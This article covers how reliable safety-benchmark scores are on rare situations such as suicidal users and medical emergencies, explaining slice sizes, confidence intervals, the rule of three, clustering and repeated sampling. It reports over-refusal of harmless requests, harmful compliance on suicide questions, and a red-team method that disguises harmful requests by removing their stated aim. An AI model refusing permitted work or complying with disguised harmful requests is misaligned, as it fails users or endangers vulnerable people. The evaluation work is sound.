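# The reliability of AI evaluation scores on rare safety-critical situations

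## What a safety-critical slice is and what its score is used for

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test a new model on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or conversations with rules for marking the replies. The model usually gets one percentage score for the whole collection. For safety, a small part of the collection often matters more than the rest, because a bad reply does most harm in situations such as when a user is planning suicide or when a request for help with a crime reads like an ordinary question. Such situations are rare in real use and often rare in benchmarks too. A score on them deserves only limited trust because it rests on few cases, and because someone had to search for those cases or make them up.

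One of the seven themes in HealthBench, OpenAI's public benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is emergency referrals, which tests whether a model recognises an urgent situation and points the user to the right care. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) notes that a missed emergency can harm the patient and a needless referral burdens the health system. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, found only 482 conversations with the emergency-referral tag. For 453 of those, most of the physicians who labelled them chose the same category. These comprise 139 emergencies, 180 conditional cases and 134 non-emergencies. "Conditional" means that the need for emergency care depends on facts the user has not given, so a good reply either states the conditions or asks for the missing facts. Only the 139 emergencies, less than 3% of the benchmark, can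 be used to measure how often a model misses a plain emergency.

You et al. also ran five models on the 453 conversations. GPT Luna wrongly chose immediate emergency care in 6 of the 134 non-emergencies (4.5%), and GPT Sol did so in 3 (2.2%). Luna's error rate is twice Sol's, but the difference is only three conversations.

A narrower slice can be even smaller. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the same 453 conversations by how soon the person needs care: at home, within weeks, within 24 to 48 hours, or now. Five emergency physicians rated each case that did not map directly onto this scale. After exclusions, 369 conversations remained. The physicians disagreed too much to settle a label for 61 and placed another 58 on the border between two levels, which leaves 250 with one clear answer. Of these, 188 are emergencies, well above HealthBench's own count of 139, so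 even the size of the slice depends on who does the labelling. Only 14 are cases where the person should see a doctor within a day or two, so a HealthBench score for "urgent, but not an emergency" would rest on 14 conversations.

### The basic terms

A *prompt* is one test case given to a model, either a single message or a whole conversation up to the model's next reply. A *slice* is the set of prompts in a benchmark, or in real traffic, that share a situation. The 139 emergencies are a slice of HealthBench, and the messages that people in suicidal crisis send to a chatbot in a given week are a slice of its traffic. A *hard set* is a slice made up of prompts chosen because models had failed on them or were likely to.

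The *failure rate* is the share of replies in a slice that break the standard under test, and the *grader* is the person or model that decides which replies those are. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67% on clearly harmful requests, so the failure rate is 5.33%. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict. Many of the failing replies about illegal drugs actively discouraged drug use, but the grader flagged them because they also contained procedural detail. A laxer standard would have produced a lower failure rate from the same replies.

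*Prevalence* is how common a situation or behaviour is in real use. It relates a slice's failure rate to failures across the whole service. If a situation makes up a share *q* of all messages, and the model fails on a share *f* of the messages in that situation, then these failures make up *q* × *f* of all messages. If *q* is 0.05% and *f* is 2%, they make up 0.001% of all messages, or one in 100,000. If *f* is 50%, which would be disastrous for anyone in that situation, they still make up only one message in 4,000. An average over all traffic would not show this problem, so slices need their own scores.

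### Hard refusals, over-refusals and crisis prompts

Hard refusals are requests that a model should decline but that don't look harmful. A request that seems tricky to its author may still be easy for a model. In the February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described an attempt to produce hard refusals in bulk. Recent models were declining nearly all of its plainly harmful test requests, so the company generated new ones and made them vaguer about their purpose. One original request asked outright for a scheme to draw vulnerable teenagers into sex work. The reworked version kept the logistics (finding young people without family support, offering them housing and jobs) but left out the aim. The new set had 70,000 prompts, 5,000 in each of 14 policy areas, compared with the 6,000 hand-written prompts behind the standard tests. The new requests turned out to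 be about as easy for Opus 4.6, which gave a harmless response to 99.18% of them, compared with 99.11% of the standard ones in English.

Over-refusals are the opposite mistake, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks dangerous. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) defines an over-refusal as a refusal where a safe and plausible answer was possible. For example, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them, or someone who asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. Ordinary prompts drawn at random produce very few over-refusals, so Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 harmless ones that still sounded alarming. They also released a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had already refused.

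The choice of harmless requests can reverse which of two models appears to refuse more often. On the standard English requests in the February system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.37%. On a new set with elaborate justifications and academic framing, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long justification as a sign of bad faith. The two sets also differ in topic, because the new one leaves out high-yield explosives, on which Opus 4.6 is unusually cautious. Both results are labeled "over-refusal rate", so a reader who saw only one of them would misjudge at least one model.

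Crisis prompts involve a user who may be in acute distress, most often suicidal. What counts as a failure varies from prompt to prompt. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic sorted its single-message tests into three groups. When a request is clearly concerning, such as a person in crisis asking for methods of self-harm, the failure is giving details. When it is benign, such as a question about suicide prevention research, the failure is refusing. The third group is ambiguous requests, such as fiction or an indirect expression of distress, where a competent human might not know what to do either. A single "suicide and self-harm score" therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind it includes.

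### How rare the situations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known public figures on prevalence. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Evaluators need the share of messages, which determines how hard it is to find test cases by sampling, rather than the share of users, which measures how many people are affected. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can shift these numbers considerably and that its estimates may change materially, so they are better read as orders of magnitude.

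Suppose an evaluator wants 1,000 real messages with signs of suicidal ideation or intent and decides to collect them by drawing messages at random. At a prevalence of 0.05% the number of draws is

1,000 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000,000.

If 0.05% of messages show suicidal signs, collecting 1,000 of them takes a random sample of about two million messages. For psychosis or mania, at 0.01%, it takes ten million. A random sample of 5,000 messages, the size of HealthBench, would contain two or three with suicidal signs on average, and about one such sample in twelve would contain none. If a model handled 99% of the messages with suicidal signs well, the sample of two million would contain only about ten bad replies to them.

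Even a developer with its own logs may have few examples of a rare situation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, a very large study for the field. With one message sampled from each conversation, about 650 messages would show signs of suicidal ideation or intent at the 2025 prevalence, spread over four model releases. Outside researchers mostly have no logs.

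So evaluators stop sampling at random. Some filter real traffic with an automatic classifier, which includes false positives and misses whatever the classifier was not built to catch. Others write prompts, by hand or with another model, which cover only the situations they thought of. Others keep the prompts on which earlier models did badly. OpenAI chose offline test conversations that were highly likely to draw a bad reply, so that scores would not cluster near 100% and hide progress. The reason is sensible, but as the company points out, the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

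### Three uses of a slice score

People use a slice score to estimate a failure rate, rank models, or predict what a model will do after release. The same score can be good evidence for one of these purposes and nearly worthless for another.

A failure rate estimated from a test is meant to apply to a larger population of prompts than the test contains. If a model mishandles 5 of the 139 HealthBench emergencies, its failure rate on those conversations is 3.6%, assuming the grading is correct. To claim that it mishandles about 3.6% of emergencies in general, an evaluator also needs enough prompts for a precise estimate, a grader whose error rate is known, and conversations that are a fair sample of the emergencies in question.

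Ranking models is less demanding in one respect. A grader that is too strict by the same amount with both models distorts their scores but may leave the gap between them roughly intact, and the prompts need not mirror real traffic if the only question is which model copes better with these prompts. But both models have to face the same test under the same conditions, and the gap has to be larger than chance would produce, which it often isn't. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model responded appropriately in 63% (±10) of its longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 74% (±9) for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic correctly reported this eleven-point drop as not statistically significant. The February card had called its longer test conversations "comparative tools" and used 98 scenarios across ten risk areas, about ten per area,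 each run ten times. Anthropic warned against comparing one risk area with another because every scenario has its own marking scheme. A model's lower score on weapons than on child safety would therefore not show that it is weaker on weapons.

Prediction is the most demanding use of a score, because the test has to resemble the product in which the model is used as well as the situation. Anthropic retested Claude Fable 5.1 on the harmful requests it had failed 5.33% of the time, adding the standing instructions that its consumer app places before each conversation, and the failure rate fell to 0.47%. Only the second figure helps much in predicting failures in the app, and only if users' harmful requests resemble those in the test. Other tests are not meant for prediction. For one stress test in its 2025 post, Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles, some of which older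 models had handled badly, and had Claude Opus 4.5 continue them from the middle. It responded appropriately in 91% of them. Anthropic says this measures recovery from a bad start, not the chance of a good reply in a fresh conversation.

Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish two goals for pre-release safety testing as a whole. One is to stress a model in situations that will very seldom arise, and the other is to learn which kinds of misbehaviour will occur in use and how often. Conventional test sets remain crucial for the first goal but serve the second poorly, because their prompts come from what the paper describes as a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs. The paper also distinguishes predicting the direction of a change from predicting its size. A test may correctly show that some misbehaviour will become more common with the new model and still be far off on how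 common. The direction may be enough to decide whether to delay a release, but it is not enough to estimate how many people will get a bad reply.

Evidence for one use of a score is easily mistaken for evidence for another. On OpenAI's hard set of suicide and self-harm conversations, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. That is decent evidence that the update helped on conversations of this kind. It doesn't measure the share of suicidal users who got a bad reply, which could be much lower than 9%.

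Several separate errors can come between a slice score and what a reader wants to learn from it:

- The slice may hold so few prompts that a handful of replies moves the score by several points.
- A model may answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next.
- Graders make mistakes, and where real failures are rare the mistakes can outnumber them.
- Prompts picked because earlier models failed on them give a distorted failure rate, and the distortion can be larger for some models than for others.
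- Test conversations can differ from real ones in length, in the instructions around them and in how obviously they are tests.

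## How much a small set of prompts can show

A model that mishandles 5 of the 139 HealthBench emergencies might well have mishandled 3 or 8 of another 139 conversations of the same kind. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on the test differs by chance from the score on the whole population, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that difference.

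To derive it, count each reply as 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't. If the failure rate in the population is *p*, this number has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent results add up, so the count of failures among *n* prompts has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* gives the failure rate and divides the variance by *n*². The standard error (SE) is the square root of what remains:

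SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Nobody knows *p*, so evaluators put the observed rate, written *p̂*, in its place. For 5 failures in 139 prompts the standard error is √(0.036 × 0.964 / 139), or 1.6 percentage points. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval,

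*p̂* ± 1.96 × SE,

which here runs from 0.5% to 6.7%. Statisticians call it the Wald interval. The 95% describes the method: over many repetitions, 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. The share that really do is the method's coverage.

Published error bars are often narrower than this. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI developers who plot error bars mostly plot one standard error either way, which captures the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling such a bar raises that to roughly 95%.

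When failures are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the standard error divided by the rate is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. With four expected failures, the standard error is half the rate, whether the evaluator uses 100 prompts or 10,000. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) stresses the importance of considering the margin of error relative to the rate. A margin of one percentage point is adequate for a rate of 40%, but it is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.5% because it is twice the rate.

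### When no prompt fails

Suppose a model answers 50 prompts without a failure. Then *p̂* is 0, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 50) = 0, and the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval rules out any failure rate above zero, yet a model with a true failure rate of 2% gets through 50 prompts without a failure 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). The interval excludes the true rate in all of those cases, so its coverage at that rate is about 64%.

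The Wald interval is still unreliable when a test finds only a few failures. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 3 safety failures in 90 cases for Claude. The Wald interval for this result runs from −0.4% to 7.0%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. *PresenceBench* instead reported an exact interval of 0.69% to 9.43%.

There are three common replacements. The Wilson interval corrects the step that goes wrong above, where the standard error comes from the observed rate. To build it, take each candidate rate *p* in turn, compute the standard error that *p* itself would produce, and keep *p* if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the limits, with *z* = 1.96, gives

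( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 50 prompts, the upper limit is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses the exact probabilities of each count. Its upper limit is the rate at which a result as good as the observed one, *x* failures or fewer, would have a probability of only 2.5%:

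Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of *n*. The lower limit comes from the same equation for *x* failures or more. With no failures only one term is left, (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/50), again 7.1%. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, and pays for that with intervals that are usually wider than they need to be.

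A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believed about the failure rate before the test. The usual choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *x* failures in *n* prompts, the updated belief is a Beta distribution,

Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*),

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 0 in 50 this is Beta(1, 51), with an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/51), or 7.0%.

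| 95% interval | 0 failures in 50 | 3 failures in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 7.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 9.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.7% to 9.4% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 9.3% |

Whichever of the three an evaluator picks, fifty clean replies are good evidence against a failure rate of 10% but poor evidence against one of 5%.

### The rule of three

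For a safety claim only the upper limit matters, so an evaluator can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. The limit is then the rate at which a clean result has a probability of 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They stated the rule for samples of more than 30.

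| Prompts, none failed | 3/*n* | Exact one-sided limit | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 61% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | practically 0 | 5% |

For the same 50 prompts, the one-sided limit is 5.8% and the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 7.1%. Either is legitimate if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.

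Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to public safety benchmarks. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still produce that result 59% of the time. Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours the lower of two possible rates. It multiplies the odds of 0.5% over 1% by about 14, but the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence.

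### Tests on simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the various intervals on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 prompts), for a total of 80,000, and they repeated this process with five random seeds. They then computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

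Even with 100 prompts, nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller sets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results, also performed poorly. Both methods produced wider intervals than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Wilson and uniform-prior Beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals tended to be too wide. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, the Wald interval had zero width for some models and extended below 0% or above 100% for others.

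In another simulation, the prompts came in groups, as when several questions concern one text, and accuracy varied between groups. In small sets, neither the Wald interval nor a version corrected for grouping had the right coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also failed, because both assume independent prompts. The only method that worked was a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group.

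Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for comparing two models. When the two sets of results are independent, the Wald interval for the difference in success rates has coverage far below target in small sets. Newcombe's interval is better, but standard software libraries don't include it. Intervals for the odds ratio (the ratio of the two models' odds of success) based on Fisher's exact test never fall below target coverage, but they are very wide. With three prompts per model, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide. Bayesian intervals had good coverage for both the difference and the odds ratio. They also did best when both models answered the same prompts, a design that usually gives a more precise comparison.

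The choice of confidence interval matters for one comparison in *PresenceBench*. One experimental condition produced 6 safety failures in 72 cases and the plain baseline produced 1 in 72, a difference of 6.9 percentage points. The Wald interval for that difference runs from almost 0 to 13.9 points, on the edge of statistical significance. *PresenceBench* reported the Newcombe interval, which runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points, and rightly does not claim a difference.

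For a single model and independent prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Beta interval. For anything more complicated, including scores that aren't simple averages, they recommend Bayesian intervals when the set is small. They concede that the Wald interval works well with thousands of prompts, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the better methods take very little time to run (the slowest took a fifth of a second).

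### Why rare failures are a harder case

Because Bowyer and colleagues drew accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, only about one simulated model in a hundred had a failure rate below 1%. They also tried some fixed accuracies for a single model, but the highest was 95%, a failure rate of 5%. Failure rates on safety slices are often far lower than that, and an average over all possible accuracies conceals what happens there. The binomial distribution gives the coverage at any chosen rate directly. For 100 independent prompts and nominal 95% intervals it is:

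| True failure rate | Wald | Wilson | Beta, uniform prior | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 90% | over 99% |

So the 92.5% average greatly overstates the Wald interval's coverage on a typical safety slice. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) likewise shows that, with 100 trials, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate does. Even with 3,000 prompts, coverage is only about 80% when the true failure rate is 0.1%, because the evaluator can expect just three failures. The threshold in the full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper, "a few hundred datapoints", is therefore no guide for rare failures.

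The Wilson and Beta intervals also lose some coverage at these low rates, but this is harmless for a safety claim, which rests on the upper limit. At 1% and 0.1%, the upper limit is never too low. All the misses come from samples with unusually many failures, where the lower limit is above the true rate. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) similarly finds that one-sided Wilson limits are a little too cautious at small rates. For 0 failures in 50, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is very slightly lower than Wilson's, so the standard complaint that Clopper-Pearson intervals are too wide doesn't apply after a clean result. Clopper-Pearson is the safest default for slices with few or no failures.

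The uniform prior is harder to defend. It puts half of its probability on failure rates above 50%, though hardly anyone would believe that a released model's replies to people in crisis fail that often. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that when no event has occurred, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another popular "neutral" choice. After 0 failures in 50, it gives an upper limit of 4.9%, compared with 7.0% from the uniform prior.

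Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects real knowledge. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its risk at 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. An evaluator could do the same with earlier versions of a model. Suppose their record justifies a prior equivalent to 1 failure in 100 prompts, Beta(1, 99). After 50 replies without a failure, the upper limit is then 2.4%, compared with 7.0% under a uniform prior. This reduction depends entirely on assuming that the new model resembles the old ones, which is often what the test is meant to check. I would be wary of such a limit unless the uniform-prior figure was reported alongside it.

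An upper limit is also a poor substitute for the rate itself in later calculations. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate, and using that figure put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. This was falsely reassuring, because Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false-positive rate, about 0.007%, put her chance at 5.3%.

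### Prompts that share a scenario

Most of these formulas assume that prompts are independent, but prompts about safety-critical situations often aren't. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 crisis scenarios and has a language model paraphrase each into 5 prompts. If the tested model misses the warning sign in one wording, it will probably miss it in the other four, so the 100 prompts provide much less information than 100 separate scenarios would.

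Let *r* be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same scenario. It is 0 if one result is no help in guessing the other, and 1 if the two always agree. If each result has variance *v*, the sum of *m* results from one scenario has variance *mv* from the results themselves and *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* from the pairs, which makes *mv* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The factor by which this exceeds the variance of independent results is the *design effect*:

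design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. For 20 scenarios with 5 prompts each and a within-scenario correlation of *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 prompts therefore give as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large as the simple formula gives. Adding paraphrases barely helps, since 10 per scenario would raise the effective size only to 36, and no number of them could raise it above 40. Adding another 20 scenarios with 5 prompts each would raise it to 67.

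After a clean result, it is better to model each scenario as having its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, than to put the effective sample size of 33 into the rule of three. Kaur warns against using an effective sample size in an exact interval, because the design effect corrects a variance and doesn't count prompts. For 100 clean replies in this example, the Beta model gives a one-sided limit of 6.4%, compared with 9% from the rule of three and 3% for independent prompts. The evaluator still has to get *r* from elsewhere, since 100 identical results contain no information about it.

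When there are some failures, the data can supply the correction. The practice in language-model testing goes back to Miller, who borrowed the clustered standard error from the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) ).

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different prompts from the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counted in both orders. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the simple one. It was 1.9 times the simple one on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and 1.1 times on another reading test.

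The formula has two weaknesses that matter for safety slices. When there are no failures, every term is zero, so the result is zero and the formula fails in the same way as the Wald interval. It also needs many clusters, because it uses the clusters in the test to estimate how much clusters differ. With a single cluster, the result is zero whatever the scores.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used real results to measure how drawing problems from few sources affects the reliability of scores and their confidence intervals. One experiment tested a small open model on school maths problems, with many variants of each template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals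 contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a close relative of Miller's method, raised this only to 85%. On coding tasks, resampling whole software projects produced intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate *r* from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results, and to widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% in the clustered maths sets and to about 95% on the coding tasks. The right value of *r* ranged from 0.74 for maths templates to about 0.03 for software projects. Paraphrases of one crisis scenario are probably closer to the maths templates, but that is a guess, and an evaluator should measure *r* for them. Qiu did not test any safety slices, and kept only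 coding systems that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks. When failures are rare, a test may find none. The ordinary interval then has zero width, and widening it by any factor leaves it at zero.

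## Why one answer per prompt is not enough

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can get a good reply on one attempt and a bad reply on the next. Each prompt therefore has a failure probability, *p*, and a single answer shows only whether the model failed on that attempt.

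Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to these probabilities in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. In March 2026 they asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and counted "direct" replies, which gave specific information on what the question asked. Directness is only a rough proxy for failure, since some direct replies are appropriate. Clinicians had rated 11 of the questions as high or very high risk. ChatGPT's app answered 8 of those 11 directly on some attempts but not others, at rates from 4% to 97%. Claude's app did so for only one, at a rate of 3%. It never answered seven of the others directly and always answered the remaining three directly.

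The two apps gave direct replies to these 11 questions at similar average rates, 22% for ChatGPT and 28% for Claude. But asking each question once would almost always have produced three direct replies from Claude's app, and usually one to four from ChatGPT's.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an evaluator draws *K* answers to each of *n* prompts and averages all the results. For a prompt with failure probability *p*, the average of its *K* answers has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. The failure probabilities also differ from prompt to prompt, with variance Var(*p*). The law of total variance allows the evaluator to add the two parts, and averaging over *n* independent prompts divides both by *n*:

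Var(score) = Var(*p*)/*n* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*nK*).

Here E[ ] is the average over all prompts of this kind. The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from randomness in the model's answers. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both. Miller introduced this split to language-model testing.

For a worked example, let the failure probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution. Their mean is 10%, but they vary widely. Half the prompts fail less than about 5% of the time, nearly a quarter fail less than 1% of the time, and 8% fail more than 30% of the time. For this distribution Var(*p*) is 0.015 and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 0.075. With 50 prompts, the standard error is:

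| Answers per prompt | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 |

With one answer per prompt, the two parts of the variance add up to 0.09, the same as the simple formula for a failure rate gives (0.1 × 0.9). So an ordinary confidence interval from single answers already accounts for the randomness of the answers, and the score is unbiased. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) drew one answer per prompt to compare the safety of open models with reasoning on and off, and put Wilson intervals around the rates. That is a sound way to estimate an average, though repeating each prompt makes the estimate more precise, up to a limit.

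Twenty answers to each of 50 prompts make 1,000 replies. One answer to each of 240 prompts would give the same standard error, and one answer to each of 300 would match the standard error from unlimited answers to the original 50. If the evaluator has 1,000 different prompts, one answer to each lowers the standard error to 0.95 points.

Evaluators of rare situations often can't do that, because good prompts are scarce or expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out the best number of repeats when each prompt costs *c*ₚ to obtain and each reply costs *c*ᵣ to generate and grade. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget *n*(*c*ₚ + *Kc*ᵣ) gives

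*K* = √( E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/Var(*p*) × *c*ₚ/*c*ᵣ ).

In the Beta example, the first ratio is 5. If a clinician-written prompt costs 80 times as much as a graded answer, the best number of answers per prompt is √(5 × 80) = 20. If prompts are free, the best number is one.

Repeats can also lead an evaluator to underestimate the standard error. Treating the 1,000 replies as independent gives 0.95 points, when the real figure is 1.9. The answers to one prompt form a cluster, as paraphrases of one scenario do, so the correct method is to average the answers to each prompt first and compute the standard error from those averages.

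The exception is a claim about only these 50 prompts, for which the first term drops out and the standard error is 0.87 points. The distinction matters most when no reply fails. If all 1,000 replies are good, the rule of three puts the average failure rate on these prompts below 0.3%. The upper limit for new prompts of the same kind is still about 6%, the same as for 50 single answers, because the evaluator has seen only 50 prompts and a few per cent of the others might produce a bad reply every time.

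### How much repeats help on real tests

Everything depends on how the failure probabilities are spread. If 10% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a second answer adds nothing. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, a second answer is worth as much as a new prompt. An evaluator can find out which case is closer from a pilot with at least two answers per prompt. Let *p̂ᵢ* be the observed failure rate on prompt *i*. Zhou and colleagues estimate the two parts as

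E[*p*(1 − *p*)] ≈ average of *K*/(*K* − 1) × *p̂ᵢ*(1 − *p̂ᵢ*),

Var(*p*) ≈ sample variance of the *p̂ᵢ*, minus the first estimate divided by *K*.

They applied this to 16 models on 99 recent programming problems with five runs each. On about 80% of the problems a model passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little for repetition to average out. For the median model, unlimited repeats could narrow a confidence interval by only 14%. The same estimates for the 11 riskier questions in Cantor and colleagues' data, along with two theoretical cases, show how much the answer varies:

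| Case | Share of single-answer variance due to random answers | Largest possible cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 83% | 59% |
| Every value of *p* equally likely (Miller's example) | 67% | 42% |
| ChatGPT's app, 11 questions | 56% | 34% |
| Programming problems, median model | 25% | 14% |
| Claude's app, 11 questions | 1% | under 1% |

Eleven questions are too few for precise estimates, but the contrast between the two apps is too large to be due to chance. Crisis prompts do not always produce unstable answers, however. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a repeatability of 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect, across three separate calls to each chatbot. This is good evidence that randomness in the answers barely affected the overall results, but it does not rule out rare failures, because three calls would miss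 a failure with a 1% probability 97% of the time.

Sampling several answers per prompt usually helps more when comparing two models on the same prompts than when scoring one model, because much of the difference in difficulty between prompts cancels out in the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that randomness in the models' answers typically added more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions did. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the finding may not carry over to sets of safety-critical prompts.

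### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) is the most direct study of how models' answers to the same harmful request vary at random. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. This produced 20 replies per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. A language model then labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

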